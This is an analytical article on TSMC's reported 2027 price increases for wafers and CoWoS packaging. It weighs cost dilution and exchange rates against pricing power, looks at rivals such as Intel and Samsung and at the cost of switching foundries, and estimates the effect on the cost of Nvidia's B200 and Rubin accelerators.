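At a margin of 66.4%, the price rise needed to offset dilution is about three times the dilution itself. Offsetting three percentage points requires a rise of 8.9%, and offsetting four requires 11.9%. By this calculation, the dilution from 2nm alone could justify the full 5% to 10% increase that Nikkei reported.

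That conclusion is too generous to TSMC for two reasons. First, the formula keeps the margin constant, which requires a much larger price rise than recovering the extra cost does. Three points of dilution cost TSMC $3 on every $100 of sales, and a 3% price rise would recover that. The other 6% gives TSMC its usual profit on top of the extra cost.

Second, TSMC's 66.4% margin already includes the third quarter's 2nm dilution and nearly two points of dilution from overseas fabs. To keep that margin, TSMC only needs to offset further costs. The 9% is therefore an upper bound, which would apply only if dilution rose by another three points in 2027 and TSMC made no savings.

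The table uses the formula in reverse to show how different price rises would change a margin of 66.4% if the cost of each wafer stayed the same, and how much new dilution they would offset if that cost rose. Both columns assume that the increase applies to all of TSMC's sales.

| Price rise | Gross margin if unit costs don't change | New dilution offset if the margin stays at 66.4% |
|---|---|---|
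| 3% | 67.4% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 68.0% | 1.7 points |
| 6% | 68.3% | 2.0 points |
| 7.5% | 68.7% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 69.5% | 3.4 points |

A 7.5% price increase, the middle of Nikkei's range, would give TSMC a higher margin than in any quarter since the third quarter of 2025 if it had no new costs.

### TSMC's margin since 2025

TSMC's gross margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It rose to 66.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and 67.7% in the second, then fell to 66.4% in the third. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the decline to larger shipments of 2nm chips. TSMC forecast a margin of 65% to 67% for the fourth quarter.

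A good part of the rise in gross margin came from a lucky move in the exchange rate. TSMC sells mostly in US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars, and a 1% move between the two changes its gross margin by about 0.4 points, according to VectorShift. The revenue figures in Quartr's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) imply a rate of 29.9 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, and a year later the rate was 32.0. This 7% change would have added about 2.8 points to the margin, out of a total gain of 6.9 points.

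The price increase of January 2026 explains less of the gain. A 3% rise would have added 1.2 points even if it had applied to everything TSMC sold, and SemiMedia reported it only for 3nm. That leaves about three points unexplained, some of which may have come from the further increases that Culpium's sources described in 2026. TSMC gave cost improvements and fuller fabs as the main reasons for the gain in the second quarter. The company gained these points even though 2nm and the overseas fabs were lowering its margin.

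If the Taiwan dollar went back to its 2025 level, TSMC's margin would lose those 2.8 points, and the company would have to charge about 8% more to make up for them. Such a change in the exchange rate would be a better reason for a large increase than more expensive materials, but Sohail doesn't list it.

The third quarter of 2026 was a good test of how much extra cost TSMC can absorb. Huang had forecast that 2nm would lower the margin by 3 to 4 points, but the margin fell by only 1.3. The Taiwan dollar weakened by about 1% during the quarter, which added half a point to the margin. If the forecast was right, TSMC made up another 1.2 to 2.2 points in other ways. Huang had said in July that strong demand, higher productivity and better use of capacity across nodes would offset part of the loss from 2nm.

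### What Wei has said about prices

Wei has said little publicly about recovering costs. In June he said he would like to raise prices. On the July call, a J.P. Morgan analyst suggested that TSMC had less reason to hold back now that memory makers were more profitable. Wei answered that for gross margin, "the higher, the better, of course", but that TSMC was its customers' partner and did not want to squeeze them out of the market.

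He then said a fair margin should be "enough for our long-term sustaining expansion". After saying he was jealous of the memory companies' 86%, he joked that he would be happy with the digits swapped, at 68%. TSMC's margin at the time was already 67.7%.

Sohail's article seems to attribute to Wei a statement in June that customers would still feel an increase of 5% to 10%, but that figure more likely comes from Nikkei's report. The transcript of the July call, where Wei made the comparison with memory makers, contains no figure for TSMC's own increases.

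The question came up again on the October call, after analysts had read several months of reports about the 2027 increases. Wei replied that TSMC has no single price standard, according to *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026). TSMC sets prices by market segment, customer and place of production, and wafers from the United States and Taiwan have different prices. 黃 also reports that TSMC plans to deal with the cost of overseas fabs and 2nm through efficiency and its technological lead. *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (三立新聞網) connects pricing to these costs more closely, presenting flexible pricing as one of the things that could offset them.

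The prepared remarks offer some support for both readings. Huang said that TSMC would work with customers and suppliers to manage the effect of the overseas fabs, which could include asking customers to pay more. Wei said that chips would account for a growing share of the value in the global supply chain, giving TSMC and its customers more chances to capture that value. A company that expects to capture more value is planning to base its prices on what its product is worth to buyers, whatever it costs to make. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard the call similarly, as an increasingly open assertion of TSMC's bargaining power.

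### How much of the increase costs can explain

Only costs that TSMC's margin doesn't yet reflect could justify an increase in 2027. Overseas fabs might lower the margin by one to two percentage points if all of the expected extra dilution came at once. Materials, power and equipment might lower it by another point, though TSMC was already paying some of the higher prices in 2026. Together they would lower it by two to three points, before any savings.

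TSMC could recover that money with a price rise of 2% to 3%. This is about a third of a 7.5% increase and roughly half of 4.5%, the midpoint of DigiTimes' range. If DigiTimes' lowest figure of 3% is right, costs could explain nearly all of the increase.

Keeping the gross margin at 66.4% would take a price increase of 6% to 9%, which is most of Nikkei's range. But TSMC would need that much only if it made no further savings, and savings appear to have added between one and two points to its margin in the third quarter of 2026 alone. TSMC is also well above its long-term goals, which MarketBeat's (2026) summary of the January earnings call lists as a gross margin of 56% or more and a return on equity in the high twenties. Its return on equity was 45.5% in the third quarter. At 2026 prices, TSMC could lose another ten points of gross margin and still meet its goal.

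Costs are an even weaker explanation for the surcharge on extra HPC orders. An extra wafer from a fab that is already running needs more materials and power but no new building, and often no new machine, so it should cost less to make than the average wafer. Nearly all of the extra 10% to 15% would be profit unless TSMC had to convert 5nm equipment or pay for faster delivery of new tools, as it might for some of these orders.

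## Whether customers can buy elsewhere

Rising costs might explain about a third of a 7.5% price increase. The usual explanation for the rest is that TSMC's customers can't buy elsewhere. This assumes that demand for advanced wafers exceeds what TSMC can make, that no rival has an equally good process and spare capacity, and that moving a chip to another foundry takes years. All three assumptions are broadly true for 2027. But they would also justify a much larger increase than Nikkei reported, so they don't explain why TSMC isn't asking for more.

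### The size of the shortage

On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank told Wei that analysts were assuming demand for 3nm and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above supply. He asked whether the real figure was larger. Wei gave no number but said "the gap is very big". If demand is 40% above supply, TSMC cannot supply two of every seven wafers customers want.

Wei expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, but he admitted that his customers' forecasts add up to too much. He said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, yet "all the truth together is not a truth". Chief executives have to be aggressive, and several may be counting on winning the same business. A shortage makes the problem worse, because buyers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But exaggeration alone would explain a 40% gap only if customers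 were asking for 40% more than they could use.

TSMC also lowers the forecasts before it plans its fabs. Wei said his staff check the buildings and racks at AI data centres to make sure TSMC's chips won't sit in a warehouse. By October, the company had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and electricity supply. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that demand still exceeded supply after TSMC had accounted for power and its customers' finances, and that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC had reason to sound confident that day, because Asian chip stocks were falling over doubts that AI companies could pay for their data centres.

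Not everything TSMC makes is in short supply. In July, Wei said that demand from consumer and price-sensitive markets was under pressure, and that on mature nodes only power-management chips and sensors were scarce. A company that designs phone processors may have weak sales and still be in a poor position to bargain, because it needs the same 3nm wafers as the AI companies, which would probably take any it gave up.

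### Why supply can't catch up in 2027

Wei said in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings* in the newsletter techsoda. The newsletter expects supply to stay tight for three years. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3nm. 张 reports that a new 3nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027. In October, TSMC added another in the same city, which won't start volume production until the first half of 2028. The company is also converting 5nm equipment to 3nm, which gives 3nm customers more wafers but reduces 5nm capacity.

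Equipment is another limit. In July, Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but by October he described equipment supply as tight. Every foundry needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for its newest nodes, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. On the July call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028, and he asked Wei whether rivals might take the extra machines. Wei didn't answer directly and talked about technology and customers' trust. The extra machines will arrive too late to affect prices in 2027, whoever gets them.

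### Intel's 18A and 14A

Intel has spent years trying to become a foundry for other companies. In November 2026, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A (short for 18 angstroms, or 1.8nm), its most advanced process in production, according to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*. The customer, which Intel did not name, will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel began risk production of 18A-P in June, making small batches to prove the process before mass production. 권 (2026), in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"*, reports that full-scale production will begin in 2027.

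The deal may be small. Intel disclosed neither its size nor when production would start (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). It may also not be Intel's first with an outside customer for 18A-P, since the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P. Intel did not explain the difference between the two. Reports have also linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac chips, but neither company has confirmed a deal.

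Intel's yields have improved, reaching 70% on 18A according to Shilov (2026) in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, but that figure is hard to judge without the die size. If defects occur at random, doubling a die's area squares its yield. A process that yields 70% on a 100 mm² die would yield 49% on a 200 mm² die and only 6% on an 800 mm² accelerator die. If the 70% refers to a 400 mm² die, the accelerator die would yield 49%.

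Intel is also short of capacity. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of manufacturing capacity. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that revenue from Intel's data centre and AI business rose 78% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that Tan's "immediate priority" was to make more of Intel's own Xeon server processors. Selling 18A wafers to outside customers leaves Intel with fewer for its own chips.

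Intel's next process, 14A, could attract more customers. The investment bank Piper Sandler named eight large chip buyers that were considering it, including Nvidia, Apple and AMD (TechSpot, *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm…*). Intel's finance chief said the number of defects was falling faster than on any process since 22nm (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*). But Intel doesn't plan volume production until 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). TSMC plans to start volume production of its own next process, A14, in the same year, and Wei says more customers are involved in its development than were in 2nm's at the same stage.

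### Whether Intel gains from TSMC's increase

J.P. Morgan expects Intel to gain little from TSMC's higher prices. TrendForce, citing Barron's, reports that the bank thinks TSMC will keep its lead through its A16 and A14 processes, which follow 2nm in that order. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, suggests that Intel and other chip companies could also charge more.

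Both could be right, because J.P. Morgan's argument is about Intel's share of foundry orders and Li's is about its prices. If 80% of dies work at TSMC and 70% at Intel, and the two processes are otherwise equal, Intel's wafers must be 12.5% cheaper for a working die to cost the same. Intel can then charge $17,500 for a wafer when TSMC charges $20,000. If TSMC raises its price to $22,000, Intel can raise its own to $19,250 without becoming less competitive.

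Intel's foundry business is in a poor position to undercut TSMC. It lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though Intel had cut the cost of its 18A process by 40% (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Its revenue was $6.7 billion, including sales to other parts of Intel (Xinhua, 2026, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*), so it lost 28 cents for every dollar of revenue.

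Intel could also gain as a seller of processors. Its main rival, AMD, buys its most advanced chips from TSMC, so the increase would raise AMD's costs and give Intel room to raise its processor prices. But Intel also buys some of the dies in its processors from TSMC, so the increase would raise its costs too and limit its gain.

Some customers may go to Intel simply to get more chips. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all struggling to get enough processor capacity from TSMC, and he thought it made sense for them to buy some elsewhere, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户* (2026). A company in that position would have no reason to buy fewer wafers from TSMC, so its deal with Intel would do little to hold down TSMC's prices.

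### Samsung and Terafab

Samsung is the only other company with a comparable process. In 2022 it began making chips with gate-all-around transistors, the design TSMC adopted for 2nm. But its foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was only about $3.3 billion, and some of that came from older nodes. If Samsung doubled its foundry revenue by taking orders from TSMC, TSMC would lose about 8% of its sales.

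Samsung's best-known contract for an advanced node is with Tesla, which agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion worth of chips by the end of 2033. That is about $2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of TSMC's 2026 revenue. Samsung doesn't publish its yields or wafer prices, so outsiders can't calculate what a working die costs there. The boom in memory chips has given Samsung plenty of money to invest, but Wei told Chan that neither money nor government support was a shortcut to making good chips.

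A customer with enough money could also build its own fab. Elon Musk plans to do this with a project called Terafab, but he may end up working with TSMC. In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity if TSMC ran the plant. TSMC had also sent a team to Texas to assess sites of its own. Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. A deal with Musk would give TSMC more capacity and remove a possible competitor.

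### EMIB-T and advanced packaging

Intel has had more success with packaging, the step that joins several dies and their memory into one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, usually puts the dies on a large piece of silicon that connects them. Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges, embedded in the package only where two dies meet. EMIB-T, a newer version, adds vertical connections through the bridges to help supply power to the dies and memory above.

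In November 2026, Microsoft became the first EMIB customer that Intel publicly named. Microsoft plans to use EMIB for chips it designs itself, under a long-term agreement that also covers Xeon processors. This agreement is separate from the one with the unnamed 18A-P customer.

When analysts asked about Intel's EMIB-T packaging in July, Wei said he welcomed it. TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting its customers' growth, and most of TSMC's business is making wafers. A customer that can't get its dies packaged has no reason to order more of them. Each package that Intel assembles from TSMC's dies therefore helps TSMC sell wafers, and may make it easier to charge more for them.

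Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether packaging could become Intel's way into TSMC's wafer business. Wei replied that packaging and wafers were two different things, and that otherwise the Taiwanese packaging company ASE would compete with TSMC in wafers too. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because Intel has advanced wafer processes to sell and ASE doesn't. A customer that trusts Intel with its packaging might later try its 18A or 14A process. That would take years, though, and Wei claims that TSMC still leads in the largest packages. He said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he didn't think anyone else could.

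### What moving a chip design involves

Quoting a customer, Wei said of choosing a foundry, "It's not buying milk from 7-Eleven." He meant that a chip designer can't switch foundries as easily as a shopper can switch stores.

A customer that switches foundries can usually keep the code describing what a chip's circuits should do, but it has to redo the layout. Each foundry has its own design rules, which set how wide a wire must be, how close two wires can run and which shapes the machines can print. Transistor speed and power use also differ between foundries. Engineers therefore have to lay out billions of transistors again and check that every signal arrives on time. Intel's 18A process adds a further complication because it supplies power from the back of the wafer, while TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes supply it from the front.

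Most chips also contain circuit blocks, such as those that connect the chip to memory or to other chips, that the designer licenses from other companies. These suppliers have to adapt each block to the new process and prove that it works in a manufactured chip. If a foundry has few customers, suppliers have less reason to do that work, and the missing blocks make it harder for the foundry to attract customers.

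The designer then has test chips made. This requires a set of masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. A set can cost the designer tens of millions of dollars for a leading-edge chip. The wafers then spend months in the fab. If the engineers find a serious fault, they may need new masks and more months of waiting. Once the chip works, it has to pass qualification, which typically includes running samples hot for about 1,000 hours to see whether they wear out early. A server or phone maker will usually test the chip again in its own product. The foundry can increase production only after these tests, and only if it has kept enough capacity free.

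Wei's estimate of about five years includes preparing the capacity and seems to assume that the customer joins while the foundry is still developing the manufacturing process. Moving between two working processes can be much faster. Qualcomm launched a phone processor made on Samsung's 4nm process in December 2021 and a TSMC-made version in May 2022. Work on the TSMC version must have started well before the Samsung version launched, and Qualcomm already knew TSMC well, but the example suggests that a move can take one or two years if the new foundry is ready.

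A chip designer that decided to leave TSMC when Nikkei reported the increases in July 2026, and needed only two years to move, would get its first chips in the middle of 2028. That would be too late to avoid the 2027 increases.

The cost depends on how much of the design has to change. The consultancy International Business Strategies once estimated the full cost of developing a 5nm chip at about $540 million, including software. Moving an existing chip should cost less. Suppose that it costs $200 million, and that the new foundry matches TSMC's yield and its old price of $20,000 a wafer. If TSMC raises its price by 10%, the customer saves $2,000 on each wafer by moving:

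**wafers needed to recover the cost = $200 million ÷ $2,000 = 100,000**

A chip designer that buys 10,000 wafers a year would need ten years to recover the money, longer than most chips stay on sale. A larger company can recover it much sooner. Analysts cited by CNBC expected Nvidia to spend about $33 billion at TSMC in 2026, according to TrendForce. A 10% price increase would add $3.3 billion a year. Nvidia's problem is finding enough capacity elsewhere. Its expected spending at TSMC is about two and a half times Samsung's annual foundry revenue, and it also exceeds the revenue of Intel's foundry business, which mostly makes Intel's own chips.

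A large customer could still move a single product, or it might start preparing to move one in the hope of a better price from TSMC. The eight companies' reported interest in 14A is therefore weak evidence that any of them will order from Intel.

### Why TSMC might hold back

Memory makers have also had more demand than they could meet, and some of their prices rose fourfold or fivefold. TSMC's reported increase of 5% to 10% is much smaller and would do little to end the shortage. If each 1% increase in price cut demand by 1%, TSMC would have to raise prices by about 40% to close a 40% gap between supply and demand. The increase needed is probably larger, because the wafer is a small part of an AI accelerator's cost and buyers would accept a large price increase before cancelling orders. TSMC is choosing to ration its wafers at a price well below what some customers would pay.

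Wei says TSMC is limiting its price increases because it wants its customers to survive and to trust it. That trust also helps TSMC decide which fabs to build, because it relies on product plans that customers share years ahead. Customers would share less if they expected TSMC to exploit those plans. The long time needed to switch foundries protects TSMC in 2027, but it also means that customers are already choosing foundries for the chips they will sell around 2030. A very large increase now could push some of those designs to 14A.

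High prices would also help finance TSMC's rivals. Customers might pay Intel or Samsung in advance to build capacity, and both companies could charge more for the wafers they already make. On the July call, Gokul Hariharan of J.P. Morgan suggested that a long shortage wasn't really in TSMC's interest, and asked whether competition affected its expansion plans. Wei said competition was the first thing TSMC considered. TSMC's spending supports his answer, because a company that wanted to make the most of a shortage would build fewer fabs.

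TSMC may also limit its price increases for political reasons. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, and many of TSMC's largest customers are American. A steep increase could lead Washington to give Intel more help or put more pressure on TSMC. Wei acknowledged Intel's "very strong" government support in July, but he hasn't publicly linked it to TSMC's prices.

Competition law restricts TSMC's sales terms more than its prices. US law generally allows a company with a lawful monopoly to set a high price. EU law bans dominant companies from imposing unfair prices, though such cases are difficult to prove. In 2017, TSMC's rival GlobalFoundries complained that it used loyalty rebates, exclusivity clauses and bundled discounts to keep customers from going elsewhere. The European Commission asked TSMC for information but brought no charges. In 2025, Tom's Hardware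 described a TSMC plan to offer better terms to customers who bought wafers on both old and new nodes. That plan resembles the bundling in the 2017 complaint and could be a greater legal risk than a 10% price increase.

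## The cost of an Nvidia AI accelerator

CNBC reported that Nvidia would probably overtake Apple in 2026 as TSMC's largest customer, and Nvidia can't move much of its work elsewhere before 2028. Yet the reported increases in wafer prices would hardly change the cost of its accelerators. A 10% rise would add about $130 to a chip package that costs Nvidia roughly $6,500 to make and sells for about $35,000. A separate increase in TSMC's packaging prices, reported in October 2026, could add more than that.

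### What goes into a B200

Nvidia sells two generations of AI accelerator. Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4nm process, while the newer Rubin chips, which had begun to ship by November 2026, use 3nm. The best published cost breakdown is for the B200, a Blackwell model with two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor.

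The main figures come from *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Nvidia doesn't publish its costs, so Epoch gave each uncertain input a range and calculated the total many times, drawing values at random from those ranges. The last column of the table shows Epoch's figures recalculated with a wafer price of $20,000.

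| Part of a B200 | Epoch AI's estimate | How Epoch AI estimated it | With a $20,000 wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processor dies | $900 | $17,000 wafer, 40–70% yield | $1,040 |
| HBM | $2,900 | 192 GB at $14–17 per GB | $2,880 |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | About $1,000 | 65–95% of packages work | $980 |
| CoWoS packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, divided by units shipped | $1,100 |
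| Other parts, assembly and final testing | About $500 | Remainder of the total | $500 |
| **Total** | **$6,400** | | **$6,500** |

The processor dies do all the computing but make up only about a seventh of Epoch's total. Memory costs three times as much as the dies. Packaging losses also cost more than the dies, because a failed package wastes the good dies and memory in it. These losses are the least certain item, and Epoch estimates them at $420 to $1,700.

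Epoch's inputs seem to date from around the end of 2025. It puts Nvidia's company-wide gross margin at about 73%, and Nvidia reported 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated a similar cost, about $6,000, when Nvidia announced the chip in 2024. Both cost estimates cover only manufacturing and leave out research, software and the rest of the server.

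Nvidia doesn't publish its selling prices either. In 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, then explained that prices would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell the chip alone. Morgan Stanley has since estimated that the 72 accelerators in a rack of B300s, a later Blackwell model, cost about $2.5 million, or $35,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Tom's Hardware reports that the bank expects a Rubin accelerator to cost $55,000. A B200 may sell for a little less than a B300, but $35,000 is also the middle of Huang's range.

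### From the wafer price to the accelerator

The $20,000 price for a 4nm wafer matches Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025. It is at the top of the $16,000 to $20,000 range in Epoch's newer data, and it makes the effect of a price rise look slightly larger than Epoch's median of $18,500 would.

About 64 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on the wafer. If 60% of them work, which is Epoch's central assumption, Nvidia gets about 38 good dies at $521 each, and the two in a B200 cost $1,042. If one package in five then fails, Nvidia has to buy dies for five packages to sell four, so each accelerator it can sell uses $1,302 worth of dies. The effect of a price rise follows directly:

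**extra cost per accelerator = price rise × wafer price × 2 ÷ (64 × die yield × packaging yield)**

At a 10% rise, this comes to $2,000 × 2 ÷ (64 × 0.6 × 0.8), or $130. The next table keeps the wafer price at $20,000 and the packaging yield at 80%, and changes only the share of dies that work.

| Die yield | Cost of one working die | Dies per accelerator sold | Added by 5% | Added by 10% | Added by 25% |
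|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $781 | $1,953 | $98 | $195 | $488 |
| 50% | $625 | $1,563 | $78 | $156 | $391 |
| 60% | $521 | $1,302 | $65 | $130 | $326 |
| 70% | $446 | $1,116 | $56 | $112 | $279 |
| 85% | $368 | $919 | $46 | $92 | $230 |

The 25% column applies only to accelerators made from wafers above Nvidia's agreed volume, at the highest reported rates.

A 10% price rise adds more than twice as much to the cost of an accelerator at 40% yield as at 85%. Nvidia's yield is probably higher than the 45% that the simple model of random flaws gave for a die this size, because it can sell flawed dies with some circuits switched off. Yields on advanced nodes range from 50% to 85% in Epoch's newer data, with large dies towards the lower end.

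The packaging yield of 80% is the middle of Epoch's range and may be too low for 2026. Epoch notes that a change to one of the masks fixed Blackwell's early packaging problems by late 2024, and that yields kept improving in 2025. If 95% of packages work, a 10% rise in wafer prices adds $110 instead of $130. With the worst yields in Epoch's B200 estimate, 40% for dies and 65% for packages, it adds $240, which is still only 0.7% of a $35,000 selling price.

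The result is similar for Rubin, which also has two very large processor dies. A 3nm wafer also costs about $20,000. Assuming only half the dies work because the process is newer, a 10% rise adds $156, or 0.3% of Rubin's $55,000 price. If TSMC had already raised 3nm prices by 15% in the second half of 2026, as Commercial Times expected, the same 10% rise would add $180.

The wafer increase is even smaller relative to the cost of memory. A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $288, nearly twice the effect of the 10% wafer rise. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that the investment bank Bernstein expects this memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the memory in one Rubin would cost about $15,300, more than twice the total manufacturing cost of a B200. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera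 Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* cites a lower estimate of $38,902 for a board with two Rubins and a server processor, with memory making up 62%. A 10% rise on the Rubins' dies would add $312, or 0.8%, to the cost of that board.

### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, which is the order of the layers from top to bottom. TSMC starts with a wafer that serves as a thin connecting layer, called an interposer. It attaches processor dies and memory stacks to the wafer with thousands of tiny solder bumps. TSMC then cuts the wafer into separate units and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that links the package to the rest of the server. The wires inside the interposer are much finer than those on a circuit board, so far more of them can connect the processor to the memory. Rubin's memory can deliver up to 22 terabytes of data a second through these connections.

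The older version, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which relies on small silicon bridges like those in Intel's EMIB. Epoch estimates that a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000, compared with $12,000 for CoWoS-S. It also assumes that CoWoS-L yields are lower than the 95% to 99% it uses for CoWoS-S.

If a CoWoS wafer costs $17,000, Epoch's packaging cost of $1,100 per B200 implies about 15 good packages per wafer. A 4nm wafer at 60% yield supplies dies for about 19 packages, of which roughly 15 survive packaging. Nvidia therefore needs about one CoWoS wafer for every wafer of processor dies. It pays a similar price for each, so packaging can matter as much to Nvidia as the processor wafers.

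Nvidia's suppliers test the dies before packaging, so that they don't attach memory to a bad processor, and then test the finished package. Epoch doesn't price these steps separately. The Thai news site RYT9 reported in October 2026 that AI chips now take longer to test, so testing matters more for capacity than one would expect from its cost.

### The reported rise in packaging prices

According to 许's *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, Commercial Times reported on 27 October 2026 that TSMC was considering raising its advanced packaging prices by 10% to 20%, chiefly for CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* notes that TSMC had not confirmed the report. Commercial Times's supply-chain sources said that demand had spread from graphics processors to server processors and custom AI chips.

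Larger packages make the shortage worse. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) explains that bigger chips and more memory stacks reduce the number of packages a machine can finish per hour. New packaging machines take six to eight months to arrive, and a new plant takes three years to reach full output. Larger packages also raise Nvidia's costs even if TSMC's prices stay the same, because fewer fit on a wafer. If a CoWoS wafer yielded 10 good packages instead of 15, each would cost 50% more, a much larger rise than the reported price increase.

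The 20% figure warrants caution. All these accounts go back to one newspaper, and some describe a range for the whole packaging industry. 东方财富网's *需求旺盛、产能吃紧！台积电据传拟上调先进封装价格 涨幅最高20%* (2026) includes outside packaging and testing companies alongside the foundries, so 20% may not be TSMC's own figure. Commercial Times had also published the same range in November 2024, when it cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that CoWoS prices would rise by 10% to 20% in 2025, depending on how fast TSMC expanded (TrendForce, *TSMC’s CoWoS Prices May Rise 20%*, 2024).

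TSMC is also adding packaging capacity, and 许 reports that its CoWoS output should pass 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. An earlier expansion eased a shortage quickly. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 99% of the world's CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025 but only 84% in the fourth, even though they were making more chips. But by July 2026, according to Wei, packaging was again limiting his customers' growth, so TSMC could probably charge more, at least for a while.

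If the packaging increase does happen, it could cost Nvidia more than the wafer increase:

| Price change | Added to a B200 | Share of $6,500 manufacturing cost | Share of $35,000 selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers up 5% | $65 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Wafers up 10% | $130 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Wafers up 25% | $326 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| CoWoS up 10% | $110 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| CoWoS up 20% | $220 | 3.4% | 0.6% |
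| Wafers up 10% and CoWoS up 20% | $350 | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Wafers up 25% and CoWoS up 20% | $546 | 8.4% | 1.6% |

Wafer prices would have to rise by 17% to add as much to the accelerator's cost as a 20% rise in CoWoS prices. In 2025, according to Epoch, the same four companies' AI chips used $8.3 billion worth of CoWoS packaging and $7.0 billion of processor wafers. At those volumes, a 20% rise in packaging prices would also add more ($1.7 billion) than a 10% rise in wafer prices ($0.7 billion).

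### Nvidia's total bill at TSMC

We can check the estimate for one accelerator against Nvidia's total spending at TSMC. Analysts expected Nvidia to spend $33 billion there in 2026, which would be 22% of TSMC's revenue, according to TrendForce. Those figures imply revenue of $150 billion, but TSMC is heading for about $176 billion. At that level, a 22% share would be nearly $39 billion, and $33 billion would be a share of about 19%.

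A 10% increase on everything would therefore cost Nvidia between $3.3 billion and $3.9 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or $463 billion at an annual rate, so the increase would equal 0.7% to 0.8% of sales. That annual rate is higher than Nvidia's actual sales for the year because sales are growing fast. Revenue was $96.2 billion in the previous quarter, and Nvidia forecasts $130 billion for the next one. Revenue for fiscal 2027 should be between $400 billion and $440 billion, and the extra cost would still be under 1% of that.

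This estimate is about twice the 0.4% in the B200 example, mainly because it applies the increase to packaging as well as wafers. In the example, Nvidia pays TSMC $1,300 for dies and $1,100 for packaging, which together are 7% of the selling price. Across the whole company, Nvidia's estimated spending at TSMC is 7% to 8% of its annual sales rate. The close match is partly luck, since Nvidia also sells gaming cards, networking equipment and racks full of other companies' parts.

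Epoch's component data point to a smaller bill. They imply that Nvidia's AI accelerators used about 280,000 processor wafers and 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, worth roughly $11 billion at Epoch's prices. Nvidia's revenue has since doubled, so its spending on these wafers might reach $23 billion in 2026. Gaming chips, server processors and networking chips could account for the other $10 billion or more in the analysts' estimate, or that estimate could be too high. At $23 billion, a 10% price increase would cost Nvidia 0.5% of sales.

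### Whether Nvidia would absorb the increase

Nvidia could easily afford to absorb TSMC's price increase. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, and its operating income was $77.5 billion. A 10% increase on everything it buys from TSMC would lower its gross margin to about 74%, still higher than a year earlier, and reduce operating income by a little over 1%.

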